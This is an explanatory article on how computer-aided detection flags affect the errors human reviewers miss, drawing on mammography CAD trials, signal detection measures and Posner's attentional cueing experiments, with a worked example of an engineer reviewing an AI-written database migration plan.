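# How automated flags affect the errors that reviewers miss

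## How flagged review works and how misses are counted

In flagged review, software scans a case, such as an X-ray, a contract or a file of source code, and flags the items it scores as suspicious. A person then looks at the case and decides what to do. Spelling checkers work this way, as do many tools in medicine, law and programming. Flags help people find the flagged errors, but it is harder to determine how they affect whether people find the unflagged ones.

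Much of the evidence comes from computer-aided detection (CAD) in radiology. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of such software, defines CAD as software that marks parts of an image, or otherwise directs a clinician's attention to them, because they may reveal an abnormality. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes the usual routine in breast screening, where these tools have been available since 1998. The reader interprets the X-rays before switching on the tool, then checks whether any of its marks point to something overlooked and revises the first assessment if necessary. The reader judges whether a marked place looks like cancer and whether the woman should come back for tests.

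Alberdi and colleagues treat the reader and the tool as one system whose output is the final decision. On that view, a better tool does not always improve decisions. If the reader would have caught the extra errors it catches anyway, the number of misses does not change.

### A plan with forty steps

Take a 40-step plan, written by an AI system, to migrate a customer database. Suppose that 5% of the steps in such plans are faulty, and that an automated checker flags 80% of the faulty steps and 10% of the sound ones. An engineer then accepts or rejects each step. Averaged over many plans, the counts come out like this:

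| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Sound steps | 3.8 | 34.2 | 38 |
| All steps | 5.4 | 34.6 | 40 |

The 5% is the prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain an error. The 80% is the flag coverage, the share of real errors that the checker flags. Most of the flags are false (3.8 of 5.4), so a flagged step has about a 30% chance of being faulty, compared with about 1.2% for an unflagged step. The checker therefore divides the plan into a short list where faults are common and a long list where they are rare, and the engineer has to stay alert while reviewing the long list.

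The engineer's decision is a hit if they reject a faulty step and a miss if they accept one. A false alarm is the engineer's mistake of rejecting a sound step, whereas a false flag is the checker's mistake. Medical papers often use "sensitivity" for both the reader and the machine, which can be confusing. For example, *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) defines a reader's sensitivity as the share of cancers for which the reader calls the patient back. It defines the machine's sensitivity, which is the same as flag coverage, as the share of cancers that the machine correctly marks.

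The example's 5% is plausible for at least one kind of text. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which tests software for flagging dubious comments in peer reviews, used a set of reviews in which 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. The 80% is optimistic compared with the results in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single AI system caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. At those rates, the checker would leave an average of 0.6 or 1.4 of the plan's two faults unflagged.

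A coverage figure also depends on which errors are counted in the denominator. Seven of Litvak's planted errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of case review in the US food-assistance programme, separates error types the software could detect from types it could not, and raising detection of the first group to 100% does not improve detection of the second. A checker that flags 80% of the detectable faults in a plan may flag well under 80% of all the faults.

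### No flag, or a flag in the wrong place

An error can go unflagged because the software marks nothing in the case, or because it marks only harmless items. Alberdi and colleagues distinguished the two in their 2004 study, calling a cancer "unmarked" if there were no prompts anywhere on the X-rays and "incorrectly marked" if the only prompts were in areas away from the tumour. The distinction matters because a case with no flags looks exactly like a clean case that the software has handled correctly, while a misplaced flag gives the reviewer a harmless spot to examine.

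How often a missed fault comes with flags elsewhere in the case depends on the size of the case and on how freely the software flags. Of the 20 cancers that CAD missed in the 2004 test set, 9 had no marks and 11 had marks elsewhere. In the database plan, if the checker treats each step independently, the chance that none of the 38 sound steps is flagged is 0.9³⁸, or under 2%, so nearly every unflagged fault sits in a plan with flags on other steps. In a five-step plan whose one fault the checker missed, the chance of no flags would be 0.9⁴, or 66%.

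When a plan contains several errors, the only workable method is to score each step, because the checker may flag some errors and not others. When there are exactly two errors, the checker flags only one of them 32% of the time, again assuming independence. The plan as a whole then counts as neither correctly flagged nor missed.

Scoring each item also matters for the reviewer's decisions. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe a reanalysis of 5,839 readers' reports on 59 cancer cases. In about 13.5% of the decisions to call a cancer patient back, the reader had picked out a feature that was not the cancer. Counting by case scores these decisions as hits. Similarly, an engineer might send the plan back because of a false flag on step 12 when the fault is in step 31. Sending the plan back is right, but its author will rework step 12 and leave the fault in.

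Laboratory studies have the same weakness when participants report only whether a target is present. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had volunteers search mammograms for a mass and press one key for present and another for absent. Kunar acknowledges that some apparent hits may have been responses to the wrong area. This is most likely to distort the count when a flag is misplaced, because a participant can respond to the wrongly flagged area and still be correct that a mass is present.

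### Discrimination and willingness to object

A reviewer's hit rate depends on both how well the reviewer can tell faulty steps from sound ones and how readily the reviewer objects. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. It assumes that each step arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold called the criterion. Faulty steps arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound steps arouse more than some faulty ones.

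The measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average suspicion for faulty steps and for sound ones, in standard deviations. At zero the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The measure of the criterion is c, the distance of the threshold from the neutral point, which lies midway between those two averages. A positive c means reluctance to object, and a negative c means readiness. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, in which z turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve:

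d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first row below is their own example. The other two rows apply the same formulas to a reviewer whose hit rate has dropped from 93% to 69%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Poorer discrimination | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

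The miss rate rises from 7% to 31% in both the second and third rows, but the false-alarm rates show that the causes differ. In the second row, the reviewer discriminates as well as before but demands more evidence before reporting a fault, as might happen if the absence of a flag seemed reassuring. In the third row, the reviewer has become worse at telling faulty steps from sound ones. The value of c also changes in that row, because the neutral point has shifted. The two causes need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually caused by a change of criterion, and remedies designed for that would fail if the cause were a loss of discrimination.

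You can't tell from d′ and c alone what the reviewer was doing. Suppose the reviewer in the first row accepts a quarter of the steps without reading them. Hits and false alarms both fall by a quarter. The formulas then give a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about +0.1, so skipping steps looks like a mix of lower sensitivity and a shifted criterion.

d′ is a pure measure of discrimination only if suspicion follows a normal curve with equal spread for faulty and sound items, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful. Small samples are also a problem. Ten plans contain about four unflagged faults, and an engineer may easily find all or none of them, but a hit rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z. A common correction is to add 0.5 each to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the numbers of faulty and sound items, before calculating the rates. More data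 would be better, but collecting 100 unflagged faults would take about 250 plans.

### Two comparisons that look alike

Suppose that engineers working with the checker find 90% of the flagged faults and 50% of the unflagged ones. This 40-point gap could arise whether or not flags make engineers miss more of the unflagged faults. The flags may simply help engineers find the flagged faults. The unflagged faults may also be harder to find, since whatever made the checker miss them may make people miss them too. In mammography at least, the handbook chapter reports a strong correlation between the cancers that the software misses and those that unaided readers miss.

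To find out whether the software does harm, the analyst needs to know how many of the same faults engineers find without it. Other engineers, or the same ones on another occasion, review the same plans without flags, and the analyst then sorts the faults by whether the checker had flagged them. If the unaided engineers also find 50% of the unflagged faults, as the aided engineers did, the flags did no harm there, even if the aided engineers found far more of the flagged faults. If the unaided engineers find 65%, the aided engineers did 15 percentage points worse.

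Alberdi and colleagues made this second comparison in 2004. One group of readers saw 60 cases with CAD marks, and another group saw the same cases without them. The group without marks caught more of the cancers that CAD had missed.

Randomly assigning flags solves only part of the problem. In Kunar's experiments, the experimenter decided which tumours got a correct mark, a misplaced mark or no mark, so the unmarked tumours should have been no harder to find than the rest. People still missed far more of them, which Kunar interprets as over-reliance on the software. But these two experiments had no condition in which participants worked entirely without CAD, so the same pattern could arise if correct marks helped and participants did as well on the other trials as they would have unaided. Evidence that flags cause harm has to come from studies that include that condition.

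For CAD, the FDA generally recommends comparing reading with the device to reading without it, preferably on the same cases. When people read the same cases more than once, it recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that memory does not carry over. It also advises against choosing test cases by how the software performed on them. This makes sense for estimating a product's benefit, since a set with too many of the software's failures would not represent ordinary use, but it leaves very few unflagged errors to study. In the British trial that preceded the 2004 study, CAD had missed only about 16 cancers among the 180 cases. Alberdi and colleagues judged this too few and assembled a set in which CAD had missed 20 of 30 cancers. Such a set can be used to measure what happens when the software misses something, but not the average effect of using the software.

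### When the flags appear

Displays can show the same flags at different points in a review. A concurrent display shows them from the start. A second-reader display shows them only after the reviewer has made a first, unaided judgment. An on-demand display shows them only when the reviewer asks.

Kunar tested all three, calling them automatic, confirm and interactive. In the automatic version, the mammogram appeared with its red box, if it had one. In the confirm version, participants first answered without the box, then saw the image again with any box in place and answered again. In the interactive version, participants also answered unaided first, then chose whether to check with CAD. Other on-demand designs work region by region. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues that Kunar describes, people clicked on part of the display to get the software's recommendation for it.

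A second-reader display is convenient for researchers because the first judgment provides an unaided reading in the same session. The FDA lists this sequential design among its examples. However, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers who know prompts are coming may be less inclined to call a doubtful case suspicious on the first pass. If so, the first pass understates what the same people would find without the software, which makes any harm from the flags look smaller than it is.

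In the more radical first-reader arrangement, described in *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, the software analyses the images and the radiologist then reviews only the candidates it identifies. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, no such system is yet licensed for clinical work. Applied to the database plan, this arrangement would cut the engineer's reading from 40 steps to 5.4, but a fifth of the faults would go through unread. A concurrent display has nearly the same result when an engineer short of time reads the flagged steps and skims the rest.

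## Mammography readers and cancers the computer did not mark

The UK's Health Technology Assessment programme funded one of the largest controlled tests of CAD in breast screening. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports on 50 people who read mammograms for the national screening programme: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Each read the same 180 cases twice, once with CAD's marks and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. Routine screening had caught 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers, found before the next screening round in women whose X-rays had been passed as clear.

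The marks made no measurable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the share of cancer patients whom readers called back was 76% to 80% both with and without CAD, and the share of healthy women called back hardly changed. Taylor and colleagues ran a second experiment that favoured the software. They chose 44 cancers that film readers had previously missed, giving preference to those that CAD had marked. Thirty-five readers called back 78% of these patients without CAD and 81% with it, a difference still small enough to be due to chance.

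There was room for a bigger gain. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, calculated what would have happened in the main experiment if readers had acted on every correct mark and lost nothing elsewhere. The miss rate would have dropped from 24.7% to 14.3%. In fact it dropped to 24.2%. Perhaps the readers simply ignored the marks, which were mostly false. To find out, Alberdi and colleagues split the decisions by what CAD had done with each case:

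| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, 45 cancers that CAD marked | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Misses, 15 cancers that CAD missed | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| False alarms, healthy women with marks | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| False alarms, healthy women without marks | 15.5% | 9.7% |

The cancers that CAD missed were also much harder for readers working without it, which explains most of the difference between the first two rows. When readers could see the marks, their miss rate fell by 1.6 percentage points for marked cancers and rose by 2.3 points for unmarked ones. Neither change was statistically significant.

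Between the two readings, 147 decisions on the marked cancers improved with CAD and 113 got worse. On the cancers that CAD missed, 73 improved and 89 got worse. If all these decisions were independent, chance would produce a contrast that strong about three times in 100. They aren't independent, since the 162 changed decisions on the missed cancers involve only 15 cancers, so I would put less weight on the result than that calculation suggests. Readers were also inconsistent, changing 14% of their decisions about cancer patients in one direction or the other, for a net gain of 18 decisions out of nearly 3,000.

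The only significant change in the table is that readers were less likely to call back healthy women when they could see that CAD had marked nothing on the X-rays. This is a benefit, but readers can't tell in advance which unmarked cases are healthy, so if the absence of marks reassures them, it should also reassure them about cancers that CAD did not mark.

### A test set full of the software's misses

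The trial could hardly test this, because each of its three sets of 60 cases contained only one or two cancers with no marks. Alberdi and colleagues therefore used the set in which CAD had missed 20 of 30 cancers for their 2004 study. The cases came from the manufacturer's collection. Apart from the extra misses, the researchers kept the set as similar as they could to the earlier ones, and they didn't tell readers that the software would do much worse. They wanted readers to use it as they had learned to.

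Twenty readers from the original trial read the set with CAD. They called back only 52% of the cancer patients, compared with an average of 76% for readers with CAD in the trial. The researchers had not planned a control group, so they could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were just very hard to detect. They then recruited 19 other readers to read the same cases without CAD, and this group called back 68% of the cancer patients. The best reader in the CAD group called back 70%, just above the other group's average.

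| Cancers | Called back with CAD | Called back without CAD | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% | 9 |
| Marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% | 13 |
| No marks (9) | 21% | 46% | 25 |

The differences in the second and third rows are statistically significant, but the difference in the first row is not. All 20 readers with CAD missed the same two cancers. Of the 19 readers without CAD, six called back the patient with one of these cancers, and four called back the patient with the other.

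The people using CAD don't seem to have noticed how badly it was doing. Only ten of them filled in the questionnaire afterwards, but four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five thought the marks had been more useful than in the original trial, because fewer of them were distracting.

### How much of the gap comes from the marks

The study's main weakness is that it did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because the second group was added later. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. If this difference had any effect, it should have favoured the CAD group, though Taylor and colleagues had found no significant difference between the professions. All of the CAD group had taken part in the original trial, but only 11 of the others had. One group recorded its findings on printouts of the X-rays, and the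 other used an abstract diagram of the breasts.

The correctly marked cancers give a rough check on whether the two groups of readers differed for reasons other than CAD. Correct marks should help, or at worst do nothing, yet the CAD group did 9 points worse on these cancers too. If those 9 points reflect a difference between the readers that applies equally to all the cancers, the remaining loss due to CAD is 16 points on cancers with no marks but only 4 points on cancers with misplaced marks.

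Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers from the second group looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. Based on their comments, Alberdi and colleagues set aside six cases as probably invisible on an X-ray. Four of the six had no marks and two had misplaced ones. Without these cases, readers called back 33% of the patients with unmarked cancers when they had CAD and 54% when they did not. This gap of 21 points is 12 points larger than the gap for correctly marked cancers. For cancers with misplaced marks, the figures are 55% and 67%, and the gap of 12 points is 3 points larger than for correctly marked ones.

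I think we should use the smaller figures. The published percentages imply that readers called back the patients with the four invisible, unmarked cancers about 36% of the time without CAD and about 6% of the time with it. If the cancers were invisible, readers must have been reacting to something else on the X-ray, and the original table wrongly counts those callbacks as detections by the unaided group. But if the cancers were faintly visible, excluding them discards evidence of harm from CAD. Excluding them leaves five unmarked cancers, of which the average reader found about one fewer with CAD than without.

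Readers with CAD also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the gap could be greater reluctance to call anyone back. The formulas for d′ and c from the previous section give a rough idea of how much. The table leaves out the six doubtful cancers and pools all the readers in each group:

| Cases | Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | With CAD | 33% | 6% | 1.1 | +1.0 |
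| No marks | Without CAD | 54% | 12% | 1.3 | +0.5 |
| Harmless marks only | With CAD | 55% | 8% | 1.5 | +0.6 |
| Harmless marks only | Without CAD | 67% | 13% | 1.6 | +0.3 |

Discrimination is only slightly worse with CAD, and most of the change is a stricter criterion. If readers without CAD had kept the same d′ on unmarked cases but become strict enough to match the CAD group's false-alarm rate, their hit rate would have fallen from 54% to about 39%, which accounts for roughly 15 points of the 21-point difference between the groups. Readers with CAD may not actually have been stricter, though, since skipping some of the unmarked cases could produce the same pattern.

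We also can't tell from the later study whether CAD made its readers stricter or whether they were stricter to begin with. The original trial helps answer this because the same people read every case with and without CAD. With CAD, their false-alarm rate on unmarked healthy women fell by about 6 points, the same as the difference between the two groups in the later study. Their rate on healthy women with marks did not fall, whereas in the later study the CAD group's rate on such women was 5 points lower. So the CAD readers in the later study were probably stricter to begin with, but their extra strictness on unmarked cases looks like an effect of the software.

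If CAD shifts the criterion for unmarked cancers by as much as it did for unmarked healthy women in the trial, and does not change discrimination, a hit rate of 54% would fall to about 43%. This 11-point loss is close to the 12 points that remain after subtracting the gap on correctly marked cancers, although the two estimates rest on different assumptions.

It would also explain why the trial showed so little. Only three to six of its 60 cancers had no marks, so an 11-point loss on those would have raised the miss rate across all 15 cancers that CAD missed by 2 to 4 points. The actual rise was 2.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The trial is therefore compatible with a loss of this size but is not evidence for it.

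### Marked and unmarked signs of cancer

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined the trial's paper forms because a reader may call back the right woman for the wrong reason. On these forms, readers had drawn the areas that worried them and rated how suspicious each one was. The researchers focused on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. An expert radiologist identified 82 signs of cancer in these cases. CAD had correctly marked 48 and left 33 unmarked. It had put the wrong kind of mark on the remaining one, which the researchers counted as unmarked.

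With CAD, readers became 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate a correctly marked sign as suspicious, and 3.7 points less likely to do so for an unmarked one. They were also 4.7 points less likely to record the unmarked signs at all. All three changes are statistically significant. Averaged over the 48 marked and 34 unmarked signs, the changes in suspicious ratings almost cancel, leaving a loss of 0.4 points.

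This is better evidence of harm than the 2004 comparison in one respect, because the same readers saw the same signs in both conditions. But the harm is much smaller, and some of it may not have mattered to patients. The 45 women had 82 signs between them, so a reader could often overlook an unmarked sign and still call the patient back because of another sign of the same cancer. The analysis also relies on one expert to locate the cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues call their results preliminary.

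Readers did not ignore the marks. When CAD marked a harmless feature, readers became 12.3 percentage points more likely to record it and 4.9 points more likely to rate it as suspicious. The second increase was larger than the gain on real signs of cancer. Some of this effect arises because marks get readers to look at features they would otherwise have skipped, and readers will misjudge some of those features.

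### Better and worse readers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used the same trial to study whether the effect of CAD depends on the reader. They scored readers on their work without CAD, as the share of cancer patients they called back minus the share of healthy women they called back. On this scale, calling people back at random scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1, and the 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers scored each cancer's difficulty as the fraction of readers who missed it without CAD. They then used the two scores to fit regression models of the chance that a reader would catch a cancer, one for reading with CAD and one for reading without, and looked at where the predictions differed.

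The models suggested a split between the six best readers and the other 44, and between 45 easier cancers and 15 difficult ones that at least half of the readers had missed. With CAD, the 44 readers' callback rate for the easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six best readers' rate for the difficult ones was 14.5 points lower (3.4 to 25.7).

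The second figure, a drop of 14.5 points, is large but comes from very few judgments. The six readers made only 89 usable judgments of the difficult cancers without CAD, and 36 of these were correct, so the drop amounts to about 13 judgments. The 1.6-point gain, across nearly 2,000 judgments, amounts to about 32. In this trial, the total benefit to ordinary readers outweighed the total harm to the best ones.

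There are two further reasons for caution. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were largest, which tends to exaggerate those effects. They also picked out the six best readers by their performance without CAD. Some of those six will have had a lucky session and would probably have done worse the second time with or without the software. They doubt that this regression towards the mean influenced their results much, because readers' scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they caught unaided. That doesn't reassure me much, because the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08).

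The 2008 analysis avoided the problem by scoring readers on both sessions together, and it also suggested that the top 10% to 20% did worse with CAD. But that estimate was for signs of cancer that CAD had correctly marked. Alberdi and colleagues speculate that experts who have seen many false marks may come to treat a mark on a borderline feature as a reason to be less suspicious. The 2013 analysis does not establish that experts missed cancers because CAD left them unmarked. CAD had missed 11 of the 15 difficult cancers, but when Povyakalo and colleagues looked separately at the cancers it had marked and those it had missed, they found no significant effect in either group. Their work is decent evidence that CAD's effect varies between readers, but weak evidence about unmarked cancers.

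### Two studies that favour CAD

The most encouraging result comes from *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003). Nineteen radiologists from Tuscany read 120 mammograms that screening had originally passed as clear, first unaided and then with CAD one or two weeks later. Thirty-one of the women had developed cancer within two years of that screening. The radiologists identified cancer in 32.2% of their readings of these 31 cases without CAD and in 42.1% with it, and 17 of the 19 improved.

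For comparison, Ciatto and colleagues simulated pairs of radiologists reading independently, counting a result as positive if either radiologist was suspicious. These pairs identified 46.1% of the cancers. Single readers with CAD identified almost as many and raised slightly fewer false alarms (23.9% against 26.1%). This is a serious argument for the software in screening programmes that are short of radiologists.

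However, the scoring could not show any harm from CAD. If a radiologist identified a cancer in the first session, Ciatto and colleagues counted it as found with CAD too, whatever the radiologist decided in the second. They reasoned that CAD is meant to add suspicious areas, never to remove a radiologist's suspicion. Their figures suggest that CAD may have led radiologists to dismiss cancers they would otherwise have suspected. In each session, the radiologists made 304 readings of the 16 cancers that CAD left unmarked. They were suspicious in 77 of these readings without CAD and in 31 with it.

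The benefit almost disappears if we count what readers decided in the second session. The 42.1% represents 248 of 589 readings. Replacing the 77 carried-over detections with the 31 that readers made in that session leaves 202, or 34.3%. The true figure may be lower, because readers may also have failed to repeat some of their earlier detections of marked cancers. The 42.1% is therefore best understood as the result of a strict procedure in which readers commit to a first judgment and CAD can only add to it.

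Even then, the gain comes from calling back more people. False alarms rose from 16.9% to 23.9% under the same scoring rule, and d′ calculated from the two pairs of rates was almost identical, at 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. The change may still be worthwhile, since a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary test, but a radiologist could get a similar result without CAD by being less strict about whom to call back.

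The fall from 77 to 31, or from 25% of readings to 10%, is large and comes from the same people looking at the same X-rays, but it deserves some scepticism. The radiologists always used CAD in the second session, and no group read the set twice without it, so something else about that session may have made them less suspicious. They had also had only a brief demonstration of the software. Fifteen of the 16 unmarked cancers had shown only minimal signs, of a kind that is easy to recognise only in hindsight. The radiologists had been suspicious of such cases only a little more often than of healthy ones, so many of the 77 may have been lucky guesses.

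The other favourable study is larger and more realistic. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) used about 10,000 mammograms from routine screening in 1996, including those of 315 women who had cancer then or developed it later. Eight experienced readers took part after two months of training with CAD. They noted anything suspicious before viewing the computer's marks, then looked again.

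Readers called back 97 of 119 patients (82%) when CAD had marked the cancer itself, and 29 of 193 (15%) when it had not. The 29 patients show that readers didn't depend entirely on the marks. Gilbert and colleagues take them as a sign that the absence of a correct mark did not mislead readers, but I don't think that follows. The same readers might have called back 20 or 50 of the 193 without CAD, and this analysis has no unaided reading for comparison.

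The 15% isn't evidence of harm either. CAD had marked 94% of the cancers that screening caught in 1996 but only 17% of those that emerged later. It therefore mostly missed cancers that two human readers had already missed, and many of these may have been barely visible. The same problem affects another comparison in the data. Readers called back 8 of the 108 patients with no marks anywhere (7%) and, by subtraction, 21 of the 85 with marks only in the wrong place (25%). The 2004 study had a similar pattern, but its readers without CAD also did worse on the unmarked cases, so some of this difference is probably due to the cancers themselves.

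### Volunteers searching for rare masses

In all of these studies except the last, cancer was far more common than in real screening. Fewer than 1% of British screening mammograms contain a cancer, while the proportion in the test sets ranged from a quarter to a half. This matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and because a reader who expects many cancers may be less willing to trust a printout with no marks. Realistic rates are hard to test with radiologists, who have little time for experiments and would each have to read hundreds of healthy cases to see a handful of cancers.

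Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, avoided the problem by training volunteers. They ran five experiments using real mammograms with masses embedded in them. The first confirmed that volunteers missed more cancers when cancers were rare. In the second, volunteers searched for a single type of cancer with the help of computer-aided detection (CAD). They missed fewer cancers when CAD marked the right place, but missed a large proportion when it was wrong.

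The remaining experiments were closer to a radiologist's task, using a range of cancerous and benign masses. In the third, volunteers searched without CAD as a baseline. The fourth and fifth added CAD to the same kind of search. Correct marks reduced misses, but when CAD failed to mark the mass, both misses and false alarms increased. People were also more likely to misidentify a mass that lay outside the marked area.

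The rise in the volunteers' false alarms doesn't fit the 2004 results, in which readers with CAD were more reluctant to call anyone back. A stricter criterion would reduce false alarms, so it can't fully explain what the volunteers did. Misplaced marks may have led them to mistake harmless tissue for a mass, as readers in the British trial sometimes did.

Another advantage of embedding the masses, which Kunar's later experiments share, is that masses without a correct mark need not be harder to see than the others. The volunteers had no experience in radiology, however, and nobody's health depended on their answers, so I trust these experiments more for the direction of the effect than for its size. Kunar later tested whether a different display could reduce the harm from incorrect marks.

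## What valid, invalid and missing cues do to attention

Mammograms make it hard to isolate how a mark affects attention, because marked and unmarked cancers can also differ in size, visibility and how long readers look at them. Psychologists therefore use much simpler tasks. Michael Posner, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, developed the standard one in the 1970s. In this task, a mark called a cue indicates where a target will probably appear on an otherwise empty screen. The experimenter measures how quickly people notice the target when the cue is right, wrong or uninformative.

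### One trial of Posner's task

Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, ran several versions of the task. In one of them, twelve volunteers went through these steps on each trial:

1. Fixation: the volunteer looks at the centre of the screen and tries not to look away.
2. Cue: an arrow pointing left or right appears at the centre, or a plus sign appears there instead.
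3. Delay: between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds pass.
4. Target: a capital letter appears to the left or right of the centre. After an arrow, it appears on the indicated side 80% of the time. After a plus sign, the two sides are equally likely.
5. Response: the volunteer presses a key as soon as any letter appears. The key is the same for both sides.

On about a quarter of the trials no letter appeared, so volunteers could not simply press the key after every cue. An arrow pointing to the target's side is a valid cue, and one pointing to the other side is invalid. Cue validity here is 80%. The plus sign is a neutral cue, which signals that a target is coming but not on which side.

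| Cue | Average response time |
|---|---|
| Valid arrow | 249 ms |
| Plus sign | 266 ms |
| Invalid arrow | 297 ms |

Compared with the neutral plus sign, a valid arrow sped up responses by 17 milliseconds and an invalid arrow slowed them by 31 milliseconds. The slowdown was larger, but the arrow was right four times out of five, so the average response after an arrow (about 259 ms) was still faster than after a plus sign.

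Eye movements don't explain the result. In an earlier version of the experiment, Posner's group tracked volunteers' eyes and found movements of more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials. These trials did not change how much the cues sped up or slowed responses. People can evidently shift attention to one side of a screen while looking at the middle. Not every kind of advance information helped, however. On half of the trials, the cue also included a letter that matched the target 80% of the time, but volunteers responded about as quickly whether or not it matched.

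The effect of a cue also depends on whether it is given each time. In another experiment, Posner and colleagues had six volunteers watch four small lights in a row. When a digit before each trial named the likeliest light, volunteers noticed that light faster and the unlikely lights more slowly. When one light stayed the likeliest for a whole block of trials and no digit named it, volunteers were slower to notice the unlikely lights but no faster to notice the likely one. The researchers suggest that people don't keep up the effort of attending to one place unless something prompts them each time. A flag on each case is such a prompt, whereas a general warning that faults tend to occur in certain places is more like the block of trials without digits.

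The target in these experiments was impossible to overlook, and a delay of 31 milliseconds hardly matters to someone who has several minutes to read a plan. When the target is harder to see, cues also affect accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues (1990) ran three experiments on detecting lights, one with cues at the possible target locations and two with cues at the centre. In all three, d′ was higher for cued targets. In some conditions the cues also shifted the criterion.

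### Flashes and arrows

The two main kinds of cue are an arrow at the centre of the screen, which has no effect until the viewer interprets it, and a flash at the location itself, which tends to attract attention whether or not the viewer intends to use it. The effect of a flash usually peaks after about a tenth of a second and then fades, and people can become slower to respond at that location. An arrow takes longer to work, about three-tenths of a second, but its effect lasts as long as the viewer keeps attending to the side it points to.

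Müller and Rabbitt (1989) compared flashes with arrows and found that each affected attention over a different time course. Uninformative flashes at random locations also interrupted people who were shifting their attention in response to an arrow. Summarising earlier experiments, Juola, Koshino and Warner (1995) report that flashes, at their peak effect, both help and hinder people more than central cues do, and that people find it harder to move their attention away from a flashed location than from one indicated by a central cue.

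People can sometimes resist this kind of capture. Yantis and Jonides (1990), in *Abrupt visual onsets and selective attention*, had people identify a letter among distracting letters, one of which appeared suddenly. A central cue showed them in advance where to look. When that cue was always right, a letter that suddenly appeared elsewhere no longer captured their attention.

Most flags combine the two kinds of cue. A red box on an X-ray attracts attention when it appears, as a flash does, and the reviewer then has to decide how far to believe it, as with an arrow. The first effect ends within a second, so in a review that takes minutes, any lasting effect must come mostly from how the reviewer interprets the box. A written note such as "check step 12" is closer to a pure arrow.

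### What counts as neutral

Researchers measure how much valid cues speed up responses and invalid cues slow them down by comparing both with response times after a neutral cue. John Jonides and Robert Mack explained in 1984 why it is hard to build a neutral cue that differs from an informative one only in not indicating location. The neutral cue has to be as noticeable as the informative one, warn people equally well that a target is coming, and make them equally willing to respond. Otherwise, it will speed up or slow down responses for reasons unrelated to where people are attending.

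The usual neutral conditions each have a drawback. *Statistical learning in visual search reflects distractor rarity, not only attentional suppression* notes that people may be less alert without a cue, while cues at every possible location may help them detect the target more than a single cue would. *Mexican Hat Modulation of Visual Acuity Following an Exogenous Cue*, a study of how sharply people see near a cued location, leaves out the neutral condition because a neutral cue might interfere with how people see the target.

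Leaving out the neutral condition can hide differences between people. *Visuospatial cueing differences as a function of autistic traits* gives the example of two imaginary people. Compared with the neutral condition, the first is 40 ms slower after invalid cues and 30 ms faster after valid ones, while the second is 60 ms slower and 10 ms faster. Both respond 70 ms faster after valid cues than after invalid ones, so without a neutral condition they look identical.

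An error in the neutral time shifts the cost and the benefit in opposite directions. Suppose Posner's plus sign left volunteers a little less alert than the arrow did, adding 10 ms to their responses. A properly neutral cue would then have given 256 ms instead of 266, so the true benefit would be 7 ms and the true cost 41 ms. If the plus sign instead made people 10 ms too fast, the true benefit would be 27 ms and the true cost 21 ms. The gap between valid and invalid cues is 48 ms in every case, so it is much more reliable than either the cost or the benefit alone. Most researchers accept that cues have both costs and benefits, because the neutral time usually falls between the other two, but the exact split is less certain.

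In studies of flagged review, the unaided baseline serves as the neutral cue. It has the same weakness when used to explain a loss by where reviewers were attending, because people working without software may also be more careful, more tired or readier to object. This matters less if the aim is only to decide whether to use the software. Any extra care people take without the software is part of what it would replace, so that care belongs in the comparison.

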